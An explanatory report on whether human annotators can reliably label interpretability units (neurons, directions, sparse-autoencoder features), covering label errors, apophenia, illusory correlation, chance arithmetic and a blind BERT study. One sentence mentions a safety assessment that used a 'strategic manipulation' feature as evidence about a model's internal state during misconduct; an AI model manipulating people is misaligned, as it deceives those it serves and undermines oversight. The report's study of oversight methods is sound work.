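# Human annotation in interpretability studies: can people be trusted to find common patterns in groups of text?

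## What annotators are asked to do and how a label can be wrong

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. In much of this work on language models, the systems behind chatbots, a researcher picks one small part of the model, collects the texts it responds to most strongly, and asks a person (an annotator) what the texts have in common. The answer, usually a few words such as "song titles" or "military bases", becomes the part's label, which other researchers take as a description of what the part detects.

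People easily find common patterns in texts, even texts grouped at random. A pattern that the texts do share may also have nothing to do with why the model responded to them. How much to trust human labels depends on how often these problems occur and whether a study's design would reveal them.

### Neurons, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model then updates that list. A *neuron* is one unit in a layer, and it produces a single number for each token, called its *activation*. The higher the activation, the more the neuron affects later layers, as Keller and Eisenmann explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). At zero, the neuron is effectively off. To get one number for a whole text, researchers often take the highest activation on any of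 its tokens.

It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one idea. Many do not. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. So researchers also look at combinations. A *direction* is a weighted combination of many neurons, read as if it were a single unit:

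a(x) = w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + … + w_d n_d(x)

Here n₁(x) to n_d(x) are the activations of d neurons on the text x, and the weights w determine the direction. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Most directions chosen at random would be of no interest, so researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to find useful ones. This is a second, small network that learns to represent the model's activations using only a few active units out of many, and then to rebuild the original numbers from those units. The directions it finds are called *features*. In a typical case, from *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026), a news classifier represents each token with 768 numbers, and the autoencoder replaces these with 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature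 will respond to one thing that a person can name.

Neurons, directions and features ("units" below) each give one number per input, so the same labelling method works for all of them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) say in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that a label should describe which inputs cause a high activation and which do not. The usual procedure does the first well but hardly addresses the second.

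### From a ranked corpus to a label

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer language model, ten from each layer. They fed the model every opening fragment of every sentence in its training corpus, a large body of Wikipedia text. "I love dogs", for example, would yield "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, they kept the 25 fragments with the highest activation.

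Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 fragments for each neuron, with one student per neuron. They were told to find and describe any pattern that occurred in at least three fragments, and to mark it as shallow (repeated wording) or semantic (a shared topic). They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6, and between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted some pattern.

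*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the same step for features, in which a person reads the inputs with the highest activations and writes down what they have in common. Some annotators also see which output words the unit makes more or less likely. *ADAG* (2026) lists this evidence alongside the top-activating texts.

The task feels natural. Here are six invented sentences, set out as if they came from the top of such a ranking:

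- High winds kept the island ferry in port all morning.
- She waited forty minutes before anyone picked up the phone.
- The committee has put off its vote until March.
- His suitcase reached the hotel two days after he did.
- Repairs to the bridge will last until autumn.
- The dough needs another hour before it goes in the oven.

Most readers will think of the label "delay" or "waiting" before they reach the end of the list, and it fits all six sentences. Two other labels fit about as well: every sentence contains an expression of time, and five of the six contain "before", "after" or "until". The list gives readers no reason to prefer one of the three.

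The same problem occurs in real groups. Geva and colleagues print one group of 25 fragments in full. In 21 of them, the last word is "press". The annotator recorded this as a pattern, along with a competing one, "press/news related", which covers four fragments. More than half of the fragments also concern video games or sport, including three of the four that do not end in "press", but the annotator did not record this pattern.

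Later work relies on such labels. In circuit tracing, researchers follow how features influence one another as a model produces an answer, and group the features by what they appear to mean. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do this grouping from written descriptions, so a wrong description can reach the finished graph without anyone rereading the texts. In its 2026 safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used labeled features, such as one for strategic manipulation, as part of its evidence about the model's internal state during misconduct.

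### Error one: the texts share nothing beyond coincidence

Suppose the unit behind the six sentences responds to a mix of things that nobody could describe, and a few sentences about delay ranked near the top by chance. The label "delay" would then describe a coincidence in the sample rather than what the unit responds to.

Geva and colleagues set their threshold of three fragments on the assumption that randomly drawn sentences would be unlikely to reach it. They did not test this assumption, and it is doubtful. If one text in twenty has a given property, three or more of 25 random texts will have it about one time in eight. That figure is for a single property chosen in advance, whereas an annotator chooses after reading, from as many properties as come to mind, which makes a chance match more likely. People also tend to see meaningful connections between unrelated things (apophenia), and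 Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that annotators reported patterns in some random groups.

Researchers can check for this error by also showing annotators groups of texts chosen without using the unit. If annotators report patterns in these groups nearly as often as in the top-activating groups, their reports are weak evidence that the unit detects anything. Reading further down the ranking also helps, because a chance pattern should be no more common in the next 25 texts than in the whole corpus.

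### Error two: the pattern is real, but the unit detects something else

Now suppose the unit responds to the words "before", "after" and "until". The label "delay" would be wrong, even though it is still true of all six sentences. Ten annotators might agree on it, and a comparison with random groups would confirm that the pattern is not due to chance.

Text that has only one of the two properties can reveal the error. "Wash your hands before dinner" has the cue but no delay, while "The train is late again" has a delay but none of the cues. If the unit activates strongly on the first sentence and not at all on the second, the label "delay" is wrong.

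Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran this kind of test at scale. Earlier work had found features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, and had interpreted them as detecting reasoning. But written-out reasoning is also full of words like "wait" and "but", so the features could have been responding to those words instead. The researchers took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became measurably more active, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations that used the three main models, between 23% and 66% showed a large effect.

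A language model ran a harder test on the candidate features that did not react to inserted words. It guessed what each feature detected, wrote non-reasoning text to activate it, and paraphrased real reasoning to keep it from activating. None of the 248 features tested met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature, partly because the standard is strict and the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The result shows how easily a feature that detects a cue accompanying reasoning can be mistaken for one that detects reasoning itself. It is not an error rate for human labelling, because the candidates came from a statistical contrast and no annotator read them.

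Ma and colleagues also suggest why features might be prone to this. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for each unit it activates. A recurring cue such as the word "wait" needs only one unit, while the content of reasoning would need many because it varies from case to case. They prove in a simplified mathematical model that the penalty can almost entirely suppress this varied content while the cue remains.

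A label can also be wrong because it is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine showing six pictures to a neuron that responds only to pets: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The researchers score each possible label in two ways.

| Label | Share of the activating pictures that fit the label (recall) | Share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron (precision) |
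|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

An annotator who sees only the top three pictures cannot choose between "pet" and "animal", because both labels fit all three. Only the pictures of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo distinguish the two labels, and the standard procedure leaves them out. Asking other people to check whether the label fits the top examples does not help, because that check measures only recall.

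### Error three: the label is right for the strongest activations only

A unit can activate strongly on one specific pattern and weakly on a looser one. One feature that Kerrigan and colleagues examined activates most strongly on mentions of nuclear weapons and more weakly on texts about international conflict in general, including troops, threats and negotiations. Another activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle and more weakly on a sentence in which somebody "shuttled" between places.

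Bricken and colleagues measured the effect for a feature they call Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% where the activation is strong and 25% where the feature is barely active. An annotator who saw only the top texts would write "Arabic script", which is right for those texts but wrong for most of the tokens on which the feature is barely active.

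This error becomes visible when annotators read texts from the whole range of activation, which they usually don't get to do. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier crowdsourced studies for showing raters only the most activating inputs. When Bricken and colleagues drew examples evenly from the full range, the median neuron scored 0 on their scale, which meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. They remark that many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have just one if you read only the top examples.

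How much the error matters depends on what the label is for. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations have larger effects on the model's output, so it is more important for the label to describe those correctly. The argument is solid for the one-layer model they studied, but they concede that it rests partly on conjecture for larger models. It is also little help to someone who uses the feature to detect the labelled thing and treats any activation as a sign of it.

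### Hits, misses and false alarms

Annotators' answers can be scored the way psychologists score people's attempts to detect something, such as a faint tone. An annotator who reports a pattern in a group that has one scores a *hit*, and one who reports nothing in such a group scores a *miss*. Reporting a pattern in a group built to have none is a *false alarm*. A strict count would accept a hit only if the annotator named the right pattern. Otherwise, an annotator who answered "delay" would score a hit for a unit that responds to "until".

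Doing this calculation for a real unit requires already knowing what the unit detects, which is what the annotator is trying to find out. Existing human labels can't stand in for the truth either. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to score automatic labelling methods against a public collection of human labels for neurons in image models. Labelling every neuron "depictions" would have matched the human labels better than any of the methods did. The researchers blamed noise and disagreement among the annotators, and concluded that the collection was too unreliable for this purpose.

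What a study does observe is how often annotators say yes. Write p for the share of units that detect some describable pattern, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then:

share of groups with a reported pattern = p·h + (1 − p)·f

That is one equation with three unknowns. If annotators report patterns in 80% of groups, 80% of the units may detect something and the annotators may make no mistakes. Or half of the units may detect something, and the annotators may also report a pattern in 60% of the groups where there is nothing to find. The 160 out of 160 that Geva and colleagues obtained is compatible with any value of p if the annotators always report a pattern. Of the three unknowns, a researcher can estimate only f without knowing anything about the units, by giving the same annotators groups that no unit selected.

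## Why people see patterns where there are none

The false-alarm rate f is unlikely to be close to zero. For more than sixty years, psychologists have found that people readily report connections in material that has none, though most of these studies used drawings, numbers and visual noise rather than groups of text. Probability is another reason to expect false alarms, even from a reader with perfect judgment.

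### From a symptom to an ordinary tendency

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word *apophenia* in a 1958 book on the early stages of schizophrenia. He defined it as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* summarises his account, in which patients first feel tense, like an actor about to go on stage. A delusional meaning may then arrive as a revelation and relieve the dread.

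Psychologists now use the word "apophenia" for the common tendency to see patterns where there are none. *The neuromodulator of exploration* (DeYoung, 2013) treats it as a trait that varies across the general population, and suggests that people who are quick to detect regularities may also read too much into coincidences and noise.

Healthy people can also have a feeling of revelation and be wrong. In one kind of experiment, people read a list of related words, such as "tribute", "memorial" and "statue", and then solve anagrams. The letters MEMUNOMT spell "momentum", but at a glance they look like "monument". People report more false "Aha" moments with anagrams like this one than with control anagrams. An annotator who is ten texts into a group is in a similar position, because the earlier texts have suggested an answer. Feeling that they have found the answer is weak evidence that it is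 right.

Two narrower terms often appear alongside apophenia. *Pareidolia* means perceiving a definite image or sound in a vague stimulus, such as a face in the front of a car. It hardly applies to annotators, who read clearly printed words. The *clustering illusion* means mistaking a chance cluster of numbers or events for a sign of some cause. For example, in the early 2000s, employees at a broadcaster's studios in Queensland, Australia, developed breast cancer at six times the rate in the rest of the state. The cluster was real, but investigators found nothing about the site or the staff that explained it. Many false labels probably arise in a similar way, when the texts an annotator reads do share a feature, but only by chance.

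### Expecting related things to occur together

Some clinical psychologists used to ask patients to draw a person, and then looked for signs of personality or illness in the drawing. In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which signs they relied on. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91% linked unusual eyes to suspiciousness, and 82% linked a large or emphasized head to intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such relationships.

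The Chapmans then gave students a set of drawings, each labelled with two symptoms of the person who had supposedly made it, such as "suspicious of other people". They had assigned the symptoms so that no feature of the drawings was correlated with any symptom. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians. The Chapmans called this *illusory correlation*.

Training does not seem to stop people from seeing false patterns. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham, who paired the names of scales from a personality questionnaire with ten statements about behaviour, again with no real association. Undergraduates reported an association for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine of them.

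King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, traced the error to the meanings of words. They showed people 40 handwriting samples, each randomly paired with a personality profile, and asked which handwriting features went with which traits. People's answers followed the claims of graphologists, who read character from handwriting. Those claims largely follow everyday language. For example, large writing is taken to mean a large ego, and a regular rhythm to mean a reliable person. In a second experiment, the researchers built in a nearly perfect correlation, which for some participants contradicted the graphologists' claims by pairing large writing with modesty. Judgments still leaned towards those claims after the researchers controlled for the real correlation.

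The size of the bias is disputed. Harris, in a thesis at McMaster University, questioned whether people grossly overestimate how often related things occur together. For annotation, the direction of the error matters more than its size, because people who share a language also share its associations. King and Koehler cite a review in which untrained judges' readings of handwriting correlated with one another at 0.30, although such readings have almost no validity. Two annotators may likewise agree on a label because they share associations, even if the texts don't support it.

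Watts and colleagues explain illusory correlation with a table of four cells. Here it is for the label "delay":

| | Text involves a delay | Text involves no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Unit strongly active | A | B |
| Unit weakly active or inactive | C | D |

The evidence supports the label only if delays are more common among texts that activate the unit than among other texts, that is, if A/(A + B) is larger than C/(C + D). If six of ten top-activating texts involve a delay, but so do six of ten ordinary texts, there is no evidence that the unit responds to delays in particular. People tend to judge mainly by cell A, because cases where both things occur are memorable and confirm what they expect.

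The Chapmans' students saw all four cells and still made mistakes. An annotator with a list of top-activating texts sees only cells A and B, and must guess from general knowledge how common delays are in other texts.

### Testing only the cases that fit

Once people have an idea, they tend to look for cases that agree with it. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". The students wrote down sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason told them each time whether the set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

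Six students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers increase by two. A student who believes this might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. Even a "no" may not help, because a set like 6, 4, 2 breaks both the true rule and the student's. The student can discover the mistake only by trying a set like 1, 5, 20, which follows the true rule but breaks the student's.

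Wason counted how often students tried sets that conflicted with their own stated reasons. Those who were right at the first attempt tried 1.79 conflicting sets for every set that agreed, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong. Of the 22 students who were wrong, 15 tried no conflicting sets. The 22 also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets compared with 8 for those who were right.

Students did not always abandon a rule after hearing it was wrong. In more than half of the cases, the next set of numbers a student tried still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first proposed that the middle number is the mean of the other two, and then that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two.

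Wason designed the task so that confirming cases would mislead people. The true rule was much broader than the obvious guesses, so a set that fitted a guess almost always fitted the rule too. In other tasks, testing cases that fit a guess can work well, because it can show that the guess is too broad. The neuron in the earlier example responds only to pets. Someone who thinks it detects all animals will soon try a bear and see that the neuron stays inactive. But these tests don't show when a guess is too narrow. Someone who thinks the neuron detects only dogs can keep testing dogs without learning that it also responds to other pets.

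Annotators in the usual procedure are worse off than Wason's students, because they cannot test examples of their own. They can only reread the list, where every text is already a "yes". Wason's finding applies most directly to studies that let annotators write their own test sentences. These sentences help only if annotators include some that should get a "no" according to their label.

### Loss of control and differences between people

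If some conditions make people especially prone to seeing patterns that aren't there, researchers could avoid those conditions. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) proposed that people look for patterns to make up for feeling that they have no control. In one of its six experiments, some participants first did a task that gave random feedback on their answers. All participants then looked at 24 grainy pictures and reported any image they saw. Twelve pictures contained a faint image, and the researchers had used software to remove the image from the other twelve. Participants who had received random feedback saw images in an average of 5.2 of the 12 pictures without one, compared with 3.5 for the other participants.

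That difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the experiment had only 36 participants. In a later experiment, the researchers showed 25 people ten pictures of randomly scattered dots. People who had recalled a threatening situation they could not control saw 2.9 images in the dots on average, compared with 0.9 for people who had recalled one they could control.

van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, ran seven experiments of their own, on outcomes such as magical thinking, belief in conspiracies and seeing agents where there were none. They found no effect of losing control, and their statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis that there is none. When they repeated an earlier meta-analysis, they found strong signs that journals had published mainly the positive results. In a student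 thesis, *Rationality and perception*, participants who lacked control even became more cautious about reporting patterns. There is little reason, then, to worry about how much control annotators feel they have.

The baseline in the original experiments is more informative than the disputed difference. Participants who had not been deprived of control still saw images in 29% of the grainy pictures altered to contain none, and in 9% of the dot pictures. Some of the 29% may not have been errors. Whitson and Galinsky suspected that the altered pictures still held traces of the originals, so they switched to random dots. Texts assembled to have nothing in common can likewise share a real pattern.

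Personality has a more consistent relationship with false alarms, but not a strong one. *Apophenia as the Disposition to False Positives* (Blain, Longenecker and colleagues, 2020) measured false alarms directly instead of asking people about themselves. One group of 1,193 people identified digits, recognised emotions and judged what others were thinking. Another group of 195 did a listening task and a word-association task. People who scored higher on openness, which covers imagination and creativity, or on psychoticism, which covers mild forms of psychotic experience, made more false alarms. This held whether or not the researchers took intelligence into account, and neither trait was related to misses.

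In *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, 594 laboratory participants listened for speech in noise. On average, they reported speech in 74% of the trials that contained it and 23% of those that did not. People with more unusual perceptual experiences made more false alarms, but the correlation was only 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation between people. They also correctly reported speech more often, so they seem to have needed less evidence before saying yes, and were not simply worse listeners.

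Screening out imaginative annotators would therefore lose some hits and probably prevent few false alarms. Researchers also can't count on false patterns looking eccentric. In *Creative, yet not unique?*, Rominger, Papousek and colleagues found that more creative people saw more meanings in random arrangements, and that other people also reported these extra meanings.

### An illusion that was partly real

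Researchers who study illusions can also misjudge what chance produces. Basketball fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found no meaningful difference between players' success after runs of hits and after runs of misses. The hot hand then became a textbook example of people seeing patterns in randomness.

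More than thirty years later, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that this kind of comparison is biased. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. For each possible sequence, take the flips that come right after a head, and work out what share of them are heads:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of these that are heads |
|---|---|---|
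| HHH | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | none to count |
| TTT | 0 | none to count |

The average of the six shares is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Across all the sequences, four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads, or half. The average is lower because it weights each sequence equally, even though HHH has two flips that follow a head and HTT has only one.

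The same thing happens when researchers calculate a success rate for each player and then average the rates. A player with no hot hand should appear to do slightly worse after a run of hits, so one who does equally well shows some sign of a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias in the 1985 data, the original conclusion reversed.

For three decades, experts called the hot hand an illusion because they were wrong about what randomness looks like, though fans may still exaggerate the effect. Someone who dismisses an annotator's pattern as apophenia can make the same mistake, and needs to calculate or measure what chance would produce.

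### When false alarms are worth their price

Reporting patterns too readily can be sensible. Mistaking a branch for a snake only wastes a moment, but missing a real snake can be fatal. Watts and colleagues cite an evolutionary model by Foster and Kokko, in which natural selection favours acting on false connections as long as acting on a true one occasionally brings a large benefit.

Suppose that a reader thinks there is a probability q that a pattern is real. Let M be the cost of missing a real pattern and F the cost of a false alarm. Saying yes has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, and saying no has an expected cost of qM. Saying yes is cheaper whenever

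q > F / (F + M)

If missing a real pattern is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the reader should report any pattern that has more than a 10% chance of being real. This is the best policy even though most reports that only just pass the threshold will be wrong.

An annotator also has more to lose by reporting no pattern than by reporting a false one. An empty answer can look like a failure to do the job, while nobody may ever check a false label. The instructions often add to this pressure, as Geva and colleagues' did. *Connecting the dots* (van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio, 2017) found that telling people to search for patterns indirectly affected their belief in conspiracies and the supernatural, through the patterns they perceived.

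Whether false alarms are a problem depends on how the labels are used. If a researcher will test every label on new text, a low threshold for reporting patterns makes sense, because a false alarm wastes one test while a missed pattern may never be found. If the number of labelled units is itself the result, each false alarm inflates it.

### How often random texts share something

Suppose that an annotator never imagines anything, and reports a pattern only when at least three of ten texts really share a property. Take a property that occurs in 10% of all texts, such as mentioning money. The chance that three or more of ten random texts have it is

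1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) ≈ 0.07

The three terms in the brackets are the chances that none, exactly one and exactly two of the texts have the property. The 7% risk is for a single property. If a reader might notice any of 20 such properties, and they occur independently, the chance that at least one appears in three or more texts is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. This annotator would report a pattern in about three out of four random groups, and the texts would in fact share the reported property each time.

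Requiring more texts to share a property makes chance patterns much less likely, as long as the property is uncommon. The table shows the chance that at least one of 20 independent properties appears in the required number of texts out of ten chosen at random.

| Share of all texts with each property | At least 3 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 | At least 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.1% | less than 0.01% |
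| 10% | 77% | 3% | 0.02% |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 49% | 2% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 96% | 19% |

Requiring a property to appear in seven of ten texts cuts the risk of a false pattern to about one in 5,500 groups when the properties each occur in 10% of texts, but only to about one in five when they occur in 30%. Annotators can shift to more common properties, lower in the table, without noticing. Someone who starts with the label "money" and finds two texts that don't fit may widen it to "business", and then to "organisations". Each wider label fits more texts in the group, but it also fits more texts in any random group.

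Chance patterns are more likely to be counted as real when the group is larger and the threshold is low. Geva and colleagues required a pattern to appear in at least three of 25 texts. A property found in 10% of all texts would meet that threshold by chance 46% of the time.

The figure of 20 properties is only an illustration. Real properties overlap, which usually lowers the risk of a false alarm. For example, texts about football also tend to mention scores. But a reader can notice far more than 20 things about a text, including its topic, tone, grammar, length and punctuation. Nobody can list them all in advance, so researchers cannot calculate the false-alarm rate for real annotators.

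### Coincidences and imagined patterns

A false alarm can be a true coincidence or an imagined pattern. In a true coincidence, the pattern is in the texts but arose by chance. For example, four of ten random texts might mention money, which anyone can confirm by counting. The annotator's only mistake is to infer that the texts were selected for mentioning money. An imagined pattern appears in fewer texts than the annotator believes, or in none. For instance, an annotator who has settled on "bad weather" may count a text about a cancelled flight even though it gives no reason for the cancellation.

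Asking a second person to mark which texts fit the label will expose many imagined patterns. It won't expose properties that the texts share by chance, because the second person will mark the same texts. To catch those, the researcher has to check how common the property is in other texts.

The arithmetic of coincidence applies directly to annotation, because it depends only on how common the properties are and how many of them a reader would accept. The psychological findings need more caution, because none of the experiments above asked people to read a group of texts and describe what they share. Illusory correlation probably applies, since it depends on the meanings of words, and the habit of seeking confirmation may apply too. The link with personality is less certain, because the tasks closest to annotation used single words or strings of letters. In *A False-Positive Detection Bias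 as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy*, for example, Grant, Balser and colleagues (2014) showed 131 healthy people strings of 15 letters, some of them random, and asked whether they had seen a word.

False alarm rates in the laboratory were 9% for scattered dots, 23% for speech in noise and 29% for altered pictures. Because the rate depends heavily on the material, these figures cannot be applied to groups of text. That rate has to be measured by testing people on groups of text.

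## A blind comparison of real and random sentence groups

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people read real and random groups of sentences without knowing which were which. The team had been looking for neurons with clear meanings in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They found plenty in a pilot with a single corpus, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried to confirm them on a second corpus. They called this an "interpretability illusion" and ran the blind comparison to find out how common it was.

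### How the experiment worked

BERT puts a special marker token in front of every sentence. The researchers used the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces for this token as a summary of the whole sentence, known as its *embedding*, and treated each number as a neuron. They also created random directions, each a sum of all 768 numbers with random weights.

The researchers calculated embeddings for 624,712 texts from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 texts from a random part of Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. Annotators saw ten sentences at a time from one corpus. These were either the ten with the highest activation for a neuron, the ten with the highest activation for a random direction, or ten random sentences.

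The researchers did the annotating themselves. Two of them read each group of ten sentences, decided whether it contained a pattern, and marked the sentences that fitted. A pattern could be any property shared by at least three of the sentences, such as a similar length or a phrase like "coat of arms".

The annotators did not know whether a group was real or random, but they knew which corpus it came from. This probably helped them ignore properties that every text in a corpus shares. For example, all the Quora sentences are questions, but neither annotator reported a pattern in any of the five random Quora groups.

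### One false alarm in three

| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average sentences per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.8 |
| Highest activation for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.9 |
| Random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.1 |

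The researchers used the 14% as their baseline. It is the share of random groups in which two people both found something, though not necessarily the same thing. In a study with one annotator per unit, like that of Geva and colleagues, the relevant figure is how often a single person reports a pattern. The 29 random groups produced 58 individual judgments. Four groups contributed two reports each and eleven contributed one, so the rate is

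(2 × 4 + 11) / 58 = 19/58 ≈ 33%

One person reading random sentences reported a pattern about a third of the time. The rate rises to 40% without the Quora groups, which had no false alarms.

These estimates are rough because there were so few groups. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 29 runs from about 5.5% to 31%. For the single-annotator rate, it runs from about 20% to 46%, after accounting for the judgments coming in pairs.

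Patterns in random groups covered fewer sentences on average, but the difference was too small to identify which groups were random. It was less than two sentences, and pattern size varied by about two sentences (one standard deviation) within each kind of group, so a pattern that covers five of ten sentences could easily come from either. Disagreement between annotators is a better warning sign. They disagreed on 38% of random groups, not far below the 44% expected from two people who each say yes at random a third of the time.

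Can false alarms explain the patterns in the neuron groups? Individual annotators reported a pattern in 42 of 50 judgments on these groups, or 84%. Suppose that they never missed a real pattern, and that they raised false alarms in patternless groups at the same 33% rate. The equation for reported patterns then gives

p = (0.84 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.76

If annotators sometimes missed real patterns, p would be higher. So at least three-quarters of the neuron groups probably contained a pattern that random selection would not have produced, and apophenia accounts for only a small part of the result.

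The same calculation gives at least 86% for random directions, which is much harder to reconcile with the usual reading of labels. The researchers chose these directions without regard to meaning, yet the annotators found patterns in them as often as in neurons. So p here can only be the share of *groups* that contain a real pattern, not the share of units that detect one.

### One neuron, three meanings

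Neuron 221 shows what can go wrong. Its top-activating Quora questions are about songs, such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" An annotator would probably label the pattern "song titles".

In the question-answering corpus, the top sentences for the same neuron begin with dates. One is about plans for a football stadium in June 2006, one about a pilot who rammed a German bomber in September 1940, and one about a newsletter from the manager of the band Queen in August 2010. The label might now be "historical events". In the novels, the top sentences show characters taking things out: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat.

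Each label fits its own group well, so the problem with "song titles" shows up only in a different corpus. Neither a second annotator nor a comparison with random Quora questions would have revealed it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues say that neuron 221 is typical and report an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. It is unclear how they got this number. Their 25 neuron groups are split 5, 8, 6 and 6 among the corpora. If these are 25 different neurons, each appears in only one corpus, so the table contains no comparisons between corpora and the average must rest on other annotations. The average also depends on how finely the researchers distinguished patterns, which they judged by hand.

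A test without annotators gives firmer evidence. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences of a corpus into five bands, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each band. If a neuron responds to something connected with a token, the token's frequency should rise or fall steadily across the bands.

Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some neurons do track the same thing across these corpora. But most of what a neuron appears to track in one corpus does not carry over to the others.

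The tokens with steady trends also tend to be unremarkable. "Can", "is" and "are" are among those whose frequency changes steadily for the most neurons. An annotator looking for a shared topic is unlikely to report that a group of sentences uses "can" slightly more often than usual.

### Each corpus covers a narrow range of text

The researchers give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that the four corpora occupy different regions of the embedding space. They formed separate clusters on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only its embedding. The sentences furthest in some direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus, and there is no reason for them to have the same subject.

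The size of the activations also matters. The researchers compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora and found that the ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, so two unrelated topics can activate a neuron to a similar degree. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than any from the other. The sentences in the weaker group may then rank highest in their corpus without activating the neuron strongly, and an annotator who sees the ranking without the activation values can't tell.

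A corpus can also lack the text that activates a unit most. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a method that inserts candidate tokens into short sentence templates and records how strongly a feature responds. One feature responded strongly to "endforeach", a keyword that ends a loop in some programming languages. The keyword ranked first among the tokens in five of six templates and second in the other. It does not appear in the feature's examples on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features, so anyone who labelled the feature from those examples would have missed it.

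### Neighbouring sentences have things in common

Narrow corpora explain why the pattern changes, but not why it exists. The researchers attribute its existence to the way BERT places similar sentences close together in its embedding space.

Random directions produce patterns easily because the items furthest along any direction are often similar. If you ranked everyone in a country by how far north-east they live, the top ten would probably be neighbours, and neighbours often have a lot in common. They might all work in fishing, but that wouldn't mean north-east represents fishing, since the ten people furthest north-east in another country might all be farmers.

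Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- **Global:** sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves in a certain direction, wherever one starts.
- **Dataset-level:** this happens only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- **Local:** sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

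Ten top-activating sentences about mathematics fit all three, but only a global concept justifies the label "mathematics" for text in general. Global concepts may also be hard to spot. If a direction combines ten of them, its top ten sentences might contain one example of each, and the annotator would see no pattern.

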